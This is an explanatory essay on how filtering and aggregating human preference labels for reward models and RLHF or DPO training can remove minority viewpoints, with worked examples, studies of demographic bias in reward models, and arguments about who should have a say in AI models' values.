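Flipping labels helped here, although it usually hurt in PrefCleanBench, probably because the Skywork detector was more accurate. Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the filter's decisions, which gives a rough measure of false positives.

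| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (earlier model) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (earlier model) | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The two earlier models scored above 90% on RewardBench, yet people disagreed with about four in ten of their flips. A developer without its own annotators would use leaderboard models like these. People disagreed with only 8% of the new filter's flips, but at that rate, flipping all 14 million discarded pairs would still make about 1.1 million labels worse.

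The 14 million labels overruled in the second stage came mostly from other AI models, not people, because the team put every pair that originally had a human label into the first stage. Most of the questions also have fairly objective answers. Information requests and coding make up 73% of the data, and LLM judges classed only 6% of pairs as highly controversial.

Minority viewpoints were more likely to disappear in the first stage. Annotators followed criteria that language models had drafted for each pair, so they were applying rules more than giving their own opinions. They prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair if they could not decide which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach "may not fully capture minority preferences". The gold model was trained on these annotators' judgments and then used to filter tens of millions of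 pairs, so any viewpoint missing from a group of fewer than 20 people had little chance of entering later.

Human guidance still improved the results. When the team repeated the first stage with only the best model and LLM judges, the average benchmark score levelled off at about 74 or 75, compared with 83 for the full process. Without human examples, LLM judges matched verified human labels on 75% of objective pairs but only 63% of subjective ones.

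### When a model of the majority judges the minority

All these filters are partly circular. A reward model learns from pooled human labels, so it mostly learns what the majority prefers. If a developer uses it to clean new labels, it flags the ones that depart from that preference. The next reward model learns from the cleaned labels, and the developer may later use it to filter labels too. If minority labels start at 20% of the data, each round of filtering removes half of them, and the developer adds no new data, their share falls to 11.1% after one round, 5.9% after two and 3.0% after three.

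Better models would not solve this, because on a question that divides people, even a perfect forecast shows only which answer is more popular.

Some evidence suggests that separately trained models reject the same human labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined an OpenAssistant reward model whose training data included Anthropic-HH. The model scored the answer that annotators had rejected higher in 26% of that dataset's pairs, although it had been trained on their labels. In most of these pairs, an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on the dataset, had also favoured the rejected answer. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with it, compared with 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it.

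Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human labels. The models could also disagree with the same labels because those labels are wrong, and Yeh and colleagues found some wrong labels in the same dataset.

A committee of models reduces only the errors that its members make independently. If the members share a tendency to favour the majority's answer, voting makes the filter better at detecting minority opinions. Suppose each of six reward models favours the majority's answer on 70% of contested pairs, and their votes are otherwise independent. One model alone would flag 70% of minority labels and 30% of majority labels. A committee that needs four votes to flag a label would flag 74% of minority labels but only 7% of majority labels. If the minority starts with 20% of the labels, removing the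 flagged labels cuts its share to 9.7% with one model and 6.4% with the committee.

The models' votes are correlated, so a committee of them behaves more like a single model. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

A mixed committee of models may not balance out their leanings, because different models tend to lean towards the same people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models with data from US opinion surveys and the PRISM conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But when Elle ranked 60 demographic groups in the US surveys by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models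 most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompts that described a particular group did not reliably bring the models closer to it.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open LLMs with those of 971 annotators who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. The study compared the full spread of ratings, so it could distinguish a group split between the two extremes from one that agreed on the middle.

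When the prompt included no demographic information, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The average gap in similarity was 0.089 for base models, which have had no post-training, and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. On a five-point scale, the larger gap is equivalent to shifting more than a third of the predicted ratings by one point. Averaged over the three tasks, every model came closest to college-educated annotators, while similarity to men and similarity to women differed by less than 0.01. When the prompt told a model to answer as a member of a minority group, its ratings often moved further from that group's ratings, and this effect was strongest for offensiveness.

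The two studies disagree about education. Part of the reason may be statistical. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a model with widely spread predictions automatically scores better against a group with widely spread answers, and they checked their group comparisons with a measure unaffected by spread. The studies also used different models and questions.

Other results are also mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared language models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable in legal contexts. On average, the models were closer to respondents who were male, white, older or more educated, but they aligned strongly with one group on relatively few questions. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used some of the same data on offensiveness and politeness as Occhipinti and colleagues. Its models also agreed more with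 white annotators. They agreed less with college-educated annotators about offensiveness but more with them about politeness, though some of the politeness differences were not statistically significant.

None of these studies measured how many labels a filter would remove from each group, and demographic groups are only a rough guide to minority viewpoints. But the studies do show that a model's judgment can't be assumed to be neutral. Because the reward models produce similar rankings, adding more of them to a committee may not help.

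Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it is built on, rather than from the annotators or the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both with identical preference data, and they traced it to the original language models.

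Replacing a Llama-based judge with a Gemma-based one could therefore change which labels a developer deletes from the same dataset, particularly where annotators had to weigh independence against closeness. In the pair about the teenager's messages, the choice of judge could affect whether the filter flags the labels favoring privacy or those favoring parental protection.

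## What filtering changes in the trained model

A filter matters to a chatbot's users only if it changes the answers they get. Removing labels changes the scores that a reward model gives, and training on those scores changes how often the language model gives each answer.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer trains a reward model on all their labels. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this split best when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher than B. If a filter like HelpSteer2's cuts the minority's share of the labels from 20% to 5.8% before training, the best-fitting gap doubles to ln(0.942/0.058), or 2.79 points, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

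### From scores to answers

If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best solution to the reinforcement learning step is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution. For two answers, Z cancels:

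odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB)/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, a gap of 1.39 makes the odds of A 4 to 1. The trained model gives A 80% of the time, which matches the annotators. After filtering, the odds are 16 to 1 and the model gives A 94% of the time.

A smaller β magnifies both gaps, because the formula divides by it.

| Penalty weight β | Share of answer B, no filter | Share of answer B, filtered |
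|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |

At a weight of 0.1, the filter makes B a million times rarer, but no user would notice, because B has practically disappeared with or without the filter. For this pair, the filter has almost the same effect as halving β. A developer could undo that effect by doubling β, but this would also weaken everything else the model learns from feedback.

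These figures describe a perfectly trained model choosing between two answers. Real training usually stops before that point, and a real model can write an answer that mentions both views. A developer may also not want a chatbot that tells one parent in five to read a teenager's messages and tells the rest not to. But the table shows when to expect a filter to have a visible effect even though the same answer still wins.

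The trained model also depends on the starting model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities before RLHF. One answer was often far more probable than the other, perhaps because each added word lowers a text's probability. If the starting model gives B 99% of the time and A 1%, and β is 1, the trained model still gives B 96% of the time, even though 80% of annotators prefer A. Filtering lowers that to 86%. In this case the starting model has more influence than either the annotators or the filter.

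### Minorities can lose without any filter

Without a penalty, the model always gives the answer with the highest score. For example, if 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% the other, a reward model that perfectly represents this split scores the first answer slightly higher, and the language model then never gives the second. Xiao and colleagues, who give this example, call the outcome "preference collapse" and show that it can also happen with a penalty if the starting model leans heavily to one side. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. It traces this to the penalty, which uses a single weight to control both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model.

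Xiao and colleagues also measured how far trained models were from the split implied by their reward model, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Ordinary RLHF scored 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. A modified penalty that rewards varied answers reduced these scores to 1.57 and 0.68. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse falls hardest on underrepresented groups. But their metrics compare a language model with a reward model and don't break the results down by groups of people.

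A minority can also lose because labels don't record how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers, here called bold and plain. For 90% of people, the bold answer is worth 1 point and the plain one 0.5. The other 10% find the bold answer offensive and value it at −10, and the plain one at 0.5. The plain answer has the higher average, 0.5 against −0.1. But the majority chooses the bold answer 62% of the time, so the bold answer gets 56% of all labels, and DPO favours it even though no labels have been filtered out.

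To isolate a filter's effect, a developer has to compare models trained with and without it, using the same β and the same method of combining labels. Training a third model on a random sample of the unfiltered data, equal in size to the filtered dataset, shows how much of the difference comes from having less data.

The filter's effect can depend on how the developer combines labels. A majority vote among five annotators shrinks the minority as much as HelpSteer2's outlier rule does, so adding the rule to a vote changes nothing in the 80/20 case. If the developer trains on individual labels instead, the filter causes the entire increase in the gap from 1.39 to 2.79.

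### When a filter reverses the winner

A filter's effect is clearest when it changes which answer wins. Suppose a user asks what to do about an elderly father who has become an unsafe driver. Answer A recommends talking to him first, and answer B recommends contacting the licensing authority. Six of ten annotators prefer B. Four of those six often disagree with their colleagues on other questions, and the other two rarely do.

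The developer scores annotators by their agreement across the whole job, dismisses three of the four regular dissenters, and removes all their labels, including the ones for this pair. Three annotators who prefer B remain, along with all four who prefer A, so A wins 4 to 3. The dismissed annotators were in the majority on this pair, but the developer removed their labels because of their answers on other pairs.

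When the starting answers are equally likely and the penalty weight β is 1, filtering lowers the trained model's share of B from 60% to 43%. When β is 0.1, filtering lowers it from 98% to 5%. A small β made the filter almost irrelevant in the 80/20 case, but here it lets the filter determine which answer dominates, because training exaggerates whatever lead remains after filtering.

Dismissing three annotators at random could also change a close result, but in this example A would win only if all three preferred B, which has a probability of 1 in 6. Dismissing three regular dissenters makes A win every time.

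Reversals also occur in real ratings. Dropping the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators reversed about 11% of majority verdicts, although the panels were small and some of the changes would have happened by chance.

### What else disappears with the labels

Even if filtering doesn't change which answer the reward model prefers, it makes the model overconfident. In the 80/20 example, the unfiltered reward model correctly predicts that one annotator in five will prefer B, while the filtered one predicts about one in seventeen. A developer who wants the chatbot to present both sides on questions where people disagree could use accurate predictions to find those questions. Ordinary reward models are already poor at recognising them, and filtering removes examples that could help them improve.

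Some methods define a correct answer in a way that makes the model overconfident. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that the true probability of preferring the better answer is 1 and attributes any departure to influences such as cognitive errors and social biases. Under that assumption, the 20% who chose B are wrong, and a method that successfully corrects the labels will train the model as if everyone preferred A.

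Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), propose a score for measuring lost uncertainty. On pairs that divided the annotators, it is

1 − average of |P − 0.5|

where P is the model's probability that people prefer the first answer. A model that always predicts 50% scores 1, and one that is always certain scores 0.5. In the 80/20 example, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.56 after filtering. But the score treats an even split as the right prediction for every contested pair, so a model that correctly predicts 80% does worse than one that always guesses 50%. To test a filter, it would be better to compare each prediction with the actual split among annotators who were not involved in training.

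Filtering can also remove the data that a developer needs to serve a minority separately. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a reward model for one cultural group. A general reward model first scores pairs that members of the group have labelled. The method drops the pairs on which the general model agrees with the group, since these show nothing specific to the group, and trains on the rest. A filter that uses a reward model to detect errors deletes the pairs on which the model and the group disagree. If the group labelled 1,000 pairs and the general model disagreed on 200, filtering with that model first would delete the 200 pairs the method needs, leaving nothing to train the group's model on.

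Strict filters can also leave too little data to train a model well. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filtered preference labels from a chatbot's users by estimated quality before training with DPO. Performance was best at an intermediate threshold, because a lower one let in careless labels and a higher one left too few labels.

### An experiment on handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment with trained models, described in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, also presented at AAAI in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety training, so many of its answers were offensive. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings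 on five-point scales. Each of the 1,761 answers had 3.1 raters on average, and the raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

The researchers then used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. In one experiment, the team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained every model on each version with DPO.

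| How the researchers handled several ratings of an answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them and rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Kept the most common rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
| Kept only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and six times as much as requiring full agreement. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering "suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment".

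Only the last row involves a filter. The other rows that don't use all the ratings show aggregation or sampling. Requiring full agreement did the most damage, but it also removed the most data. The extended version of the paper (2025) notes that this dataset was smaller but doesn't give its size. If raters agreed fully on about 15% of answers, only around 260 of the 1,761 were left. The researchers did not train a model on 260 answers chosen at random, so the loss from removing contested answers can't be separated from the loss from having so few examples.

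Majority voting may have done poorly because each answer had too few raters. If two people give different ratings on a five-point scale, or three people give three different ratings, no rating is more common than the others, so the "majority" rating is chosen at random. Majority voting therefore often amounted to picking one person's rating, which would explain why it did little better than keeping only the first rating. With more raters per answer, it might have done much better. Data size doesn't explain the poor result, because averaging also left one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all.

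The experiment also doesn't test whether minority perspectives survived. It used another AI model to measure toxicity, so a less toxic model counts as better even if some participants had considered the original answers acceptable. Averaging nearly matched the best result, although it hides who disagreed and by how much. To support the claim about suppression, the researchers would have needed to compare each model's behaviour with the ratings of the people in the minority.

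All five versions had already gone through some screening. The team recruited only people with approval ratings above 95% on the recruitment site Prolific, then removed about a quarter of them for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating for every quality. Unlike agreement scores, these later checks don't compare participants with one another.

### What happens when one group's labels replace another's

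In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Comparing these models gives an idea of how much a filter could change a model by removing one group's ratings.

The groups judged the same kinds of answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. (The paper describes these as differences of 18% and 44% in the ratings, but its statistical tables show that they are differences in odds.)

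The trained models differed less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

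Switching from all ratings to a majority vote changed average toxicity by 0.084, and replacing all of the women's ratings with men's changed it by less than half as much. A filter would rarely remove all of one group's labels, so apart from the loss of data, it would probably change this average even less. But an average over many prompts can hide large changes on the few questions where a group's view is distinctive. Each group also contains many viewpoints. Agreement on toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

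### Whom the majority label represents

Researchers had noticed the uneven effects of aggregating labels before RLHF became widespread. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) analysed eight labelling tasks from three public datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels.

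Most annotators matched the majority about equally well on joy, but 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3 on disgust. In the sentiment dataset, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators, about a third, also had very low agreement with the majority. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may have been careless. Kappa can also be low when a label is rare, as disgust probably is in ordinary comments, because a few disagreements then have a large effect on it.

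The sentiment dataset includes annotators' race, gender and political affiliation. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation were not. Kappa varied far more within each racial group than between the two groups (the standard deviation was 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators).

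Prabhakaran and colleagues studied majority voting and did not remove annotators or train a model, but their figures suggest what a filter would do. If the kappa scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, dismissing everyone with a score below 0.3 would remove about 32% of White annotators and 40% of Black annotators. Majority voting already gives these annotators' dissenting labels little influence, and dismissal would also remove the labels they gave when they were in the majority.

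### The missing study

A brief literature search found no study that follows a filter from the labels it removes to the trained model's effects on different groups. Such a study may exist, but the closest ones found each cover only part of this process.

*CleanRM* (2026) tests how correcting preference labels affects the language models trained from them. The researchers trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, and used them to train two language models with reinforcement learning. Without correction, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three existing correction methods raised this to between 0.689 and 0.727, and the paper's own method scored highest. The methods also improved safety on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence that correcting labels can make a model safer overall, but the scores don't measure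 whether some annotators' ideas of safety counted for less afterwards.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) removed outlying human judgements about the moral content of texts, and classifiers trained on the remaining judgements performed better on all three datasets tested. The paper recommends refining the removal rules so that they don't mainly discard labels from particular demographic groups, but it doesn't establish whether filtering removes minority viewpoints.

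Researchers have shown that this comparison is feasible outside language models. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) cleaned two standard datasets, trained models on them, and compared how often the models gave a favourable prediction to men and women in one dataset and to older and younger people in the other. Removing duplicates and planted false data improved accuracy, while a separate technique improved fairness. On one dataset, applying the fairness technique before cleaning produced a less fair model than applying it afterwards. A similar experiment with preference data would need the original labels, a record of who gave each one, and enough computing power to train a model with and without the filter.

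## Deciding whose disagreement should be kept

Even a study that traced every deleted label to its effect on the trained model couldn't settle whether the deletion was unfair. A critic who calls the loss of a viewpoint unfair has to explain who should have a say in a model's values and how filtering denies it to them. The argument has four premises:

1. People whom a model affects have some claim to a say in its values.
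2. Annotators' judgements are one channel for that say.
3. Filters close the channel more often to some viewpoints than to others.
4. Filters do so without stated reasons that people with those viewpoints could answer.

If all four are true, the developer owes these people a justification.

### Who has a claim to a say

OpenAI accepts the first premise, writing in *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey, that "no single person or institution" should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

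Customers have no such claim on most products. A newspaper's readers don't vote on its editorials, and they can buy another paper. The case for treating AI models differently rests on their influence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with chatbots raised the share of people who said they would vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. A shift of that size can decide an election, which affects people who have never used a chatbot, so the claim can't belong to customers alone.

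Deciding who should speak for everyone else is harder. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers several candidates. Users' conversations show how people really use AI, but they leave out everyone who doesn't use it. Paid study participants and poll respondents can answer more detailed questions, but only the ones researchers choose. The choice of group affects the result. In polls Dai describes, AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

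The claim also has limits. It covers values and not facts, and someone who loses a fair vote has still had a say.

### The role of the annotators

The second premise depends on why the developer asked for judgements in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- As an extension of the developer, they apply its preferences to cases that it has no time to judge itself.
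- As a source of evidence, they help it find out something, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- As an authority, they decide how the model should behave because they represent the population, much like a small legislature.

The InstructGPT paper says "we are aligning to our preferences". The annotators' job was therefore to apply the developer's preferences, and removing those who diverged from them served that purpose and was not censorship.

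If the developer wants to know what a community thinks, the same filter defeats the purpose because it discards unusual answers, which are part of what the community thinks. Annotators have the strongest claim to keep their labels when they serve as an authority, but Coyne argues that they have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Ordinary annotation jobs rarely meet either condition.

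Developers often leave the annotator's role unclear. The instructions for InstructGPT's annotators called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could read this as a question about company policy, personal judgement or community standards, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little. A filter can then discard an annotator's feedback because they misunderstood the job.

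Crowdworkers' role can also change after they finish the work. When Anthropic collected the Anthropic-HH dataset, it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". It banned a small number of people for very poor work but did not filter by agreement. Other researchers later cleaned the dataset with committees of reward models, and so judged the workers' interpretations by a standard the workers had never been given.

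Coyne's analysis narrows the second premise without refuting it. Annotators give the public a say only when a developer asks them for their own or their community's views, or tells the public that it does. If a company credits "human preferences" for its model's values but overrules annotators who disagree with it, it makes them look responsible for its own decisions.

### Unequal losses and missing reasons

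Some evidence suggests that filters affect viewpoints unequally. For example, the PluriHarms filter would mostly have removed permissive annotators. Published totals usually can't show whether a filter has this effect. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. The annotators were a small group of PhD students working from explicit criteria. The 15% figure does not show whose judgements were removed.

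Ahmed (2026), in *The disciplinary soul of AI*, argues for unequal treatment with an example from Bangladesh. Three Hindu and three Muslim annotators rated the toxicity of more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict from 1 to 10. One post claimed that the hijab and peace were hard to combine and told readers to pick one and ban the other. The rules focused on explicit threats and attacks on named groups, so under them the post would score 2 or 3. One annotator recognised it as the kind of sentence that has preceded real violence, but felt pressure to give the low score anyway. Everyone in the room understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated.

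If she complied, her dissent was lost before any filter ran. Restoring every deleted label would not recover it, and an auditor would count her as part of the consensus. Ahmed's example therefore supports a broader complaint about annotation more than it supports the premise about filters.

Ahmed's team also read more than 300 papers and concluded that the industry treats the majority's answer as the truth and deletes a lone dissenting label as noise. That conclusion is too sweeping for research practice, since Klie and colleagues found majority voting in only about a third of the relevant papers and filtering by agreement in fewer than a tenth.

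Ahmed has a stronger objection, that nobody argues with the lone dissenter. A rule about the distance between scores gives no reason to think that a particular judgement is wrong. The annotator can't answer it, because it doesn't address what they thought. Filters do have a general rationale, that unusual labels are more likely to be mistakes, and NVIDIA published the exact rules it used for HelpSteer2. But when a company keeps its rules secret, outsiders can't dispute even that general rationale.

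### Three complaints that can come apart

Critics of filtering may object to unequal treatment of annotators, a model that serves some users worse, or a false picture of public opinion. One filter can cause all three, but each can occur alone. Suppose 100 annotators judge the pair about a teenager's private messages, and 80 choose answer A, which puts privacy first, while 20 choose answer B, which puts safety first.

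In one version, the developer asks annotators for their personal views, dismisses the 20 who choose B, and replaces them with 20 others who also choose B. It keeps the new labels, so the training data shows the same split of opinion and the model doesn't change. But the dismissed annotators have lost paid work for answering honestly.

In another case, the developer pays everyone but drops every pair about teenagers' privacy because people disagree about the topic, and it publishes a notice saying so. This treats both sides alike and makes no false claim about what people think. But parents who ask the model about teenagers' privacy may still get worse advice than people who ask about less divisive topics.

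Suppose the developer keeps all 100 labels and trains a model that explains both views well. But all its annotators are graduate students, and half of the general public would choose B. If the developer then announces that 80% of people put privacy first, it misrepresents the public, even though it has treated its annotators equally and may serve every user well.

Restoring deleted labels would help only the parents in the second version. The dismissed annotators need their jobs back or a way to appeal, and correcting the false announcement requires a better sample or a more modest claim.

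*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people on different sides of political issues rate the same model differently. In the study, 7,434 people in the United States each rated four AI answers to contested political questions, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from those on the more conservative side. The gap was 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.01 for Grok 4.1, although Grok's small gap came with lower approval from liberals. The study did not examine how the companies had trained these models, so it can't show that filtering caused the gaps.

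### When dissent is wrong or harmful

One objection is that nobody has a right to keep a false statement or a call for violence in the training data. This is correct, but the premise about people having a say in values doesn't require such a right. A developer can also delete the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe without depriving anyone of a say. Coyne likewise limits an annotator's authority to reasonable views of what counts as harmful.

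However, a filter that measures agreement doesn't measure falsehood or harm. If two people in a group of three call the hijab post safe and one calls it dangerous, the filter removes the warning. Coyne uses standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know, to argue that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will hurt a group. If so, removing lone dissenters can make a model less safe. A developer who wants to exclude labels that endorse harm can write a rule against them and apply it to the majority too.

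Separating facts from values takes judgement. Stray and colleagues limited their study to policy questions, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Many requests involve both. Whether reading a teenager's messages makes the teenager safer is a factual question, but how much privacy that safety is worth is a question of values. An annotator could be wrong about the safety benefit and still have a reasonable view on privacy.

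### When the developer publishes its own principles

A company may also reply that it is responsible for its product and can choose its values, as long as it does so openly. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and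 sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

This reply works well where annotators only act on the developer's behalf. Publication also gives critics something to dispute. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach.

But a developer may need dissent to meet its own published principles. Askell and colleagues want people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy. They acknowledge that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and aim for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. Anthropic can't find out whether it has met these aims without asking people who disagree with one another. Coyne argues more generally that a developer who wants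 to follow the community's judgements should design its annotation process to measure them. Discarding dissenters would then work against the developer's stated goal.

OpenAI's principles are also in tension with some cleaning methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The passage is about how the finished assistant treats people and does not mention training data, but a filter that reverses an annotator's label makes the same kind of decision without the annotator's knowledge.

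### How OpenAI used public input

OpenAI's 2025 survey, which it called collective alignment, tried to base published principles partly on public views. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

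The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The company turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. It adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

The 80% figure could hide a minority viewpoint because it is an average. It would be about the same whether everyone disagreed with the Spec a fifth of the time or a fifth of the participants disagreed with it almost always, but only the second case would show that the Spec leaves out a group's values.

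OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. One of its methods was an automated loop in which a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought it closer to the crowd's rankings. Such a loop can improve its score while ignoring a small group. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone where values conflict, and left the participants' disagreements for future research. It also didn't ask participants to check the final proposals.

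The exercise still did more for dissenters than a secret filter does. Participants gave reasons, OpenAI described how it handled their input, and it released the dataset, so other researchers can search for views that the summary misses. But participants could only advise OpenAI, which made the decisions. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, so participants had the least influence over the principles that matter most when instructions conflict.

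### Unrepresentative annotators

Another objection is that annotators never represented the public, so keeping every label only preserves a distorted sample. InstructGPT's contractors and *Omni-Reward*'s PhD students, for example, were not a cross-section of the public. Changing the pay might change who takes part, but it is hard to know how. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but can be substantial elsewhere.

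A filter can make a distorted sample much harder to correct. Suppose 40% of the public holds a view but only 20% of annotators do. A developer who knows both figures can restore the right balance by counting each of these annotators' labels about 2.7 times. If a rule like HelpSteer2's cuts their share to 5.8% before this correction, each remaining label must count about 11 times. A few careless mistakes among those labels would then have a large effect. If none of the labels remain, no weighting can restore the view.

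Filtering can also bring a sample closer to the public by accident. If 20% of annotators hold the view but only 5% of the public does, the same rule removes most of the excess. Testing the complaint about misrepresentation therefore requires data on the public's views as well as the annotations.

### Demographic groups and opinions

Critics often test for lost viewpoints by comparing demographic groups, but people in the same group disagree about many things, as the PluriHarms ratings showed. Political labels have a similar weakness. Stray and colleagues found that many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide. A developer who keeps equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could still lose most of the people on one side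 of the death penalty debate.

This is a good reason to ask people directly where they stand on the issue, as Stray and colleagues did, but demographics still matter. A filter that dismisses Black workers more often for work of the same quality treats them unfairly, whatever their opinions are. Members of a group may also know things that a survey of opinions would miss, such as which phrases have preceded violence against their community.

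### Four standards for a fair result

A developer who keeps the dissenting labels must still decide how much they should count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on how training compresses human feedback, cites earlier research in social choice, the theory of collective decisions, which treats this as a choice about values and not a neutral technical step. Four standards are possible:

- Majority rule: the model gives the answer that most people prefer.
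- Proportional influence: each side shapes the model's answers in proportion to its size.
- Protection of the worst-off group: the model gives the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it least.
- Equal approval: the model gives the answer that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level they can reach together.

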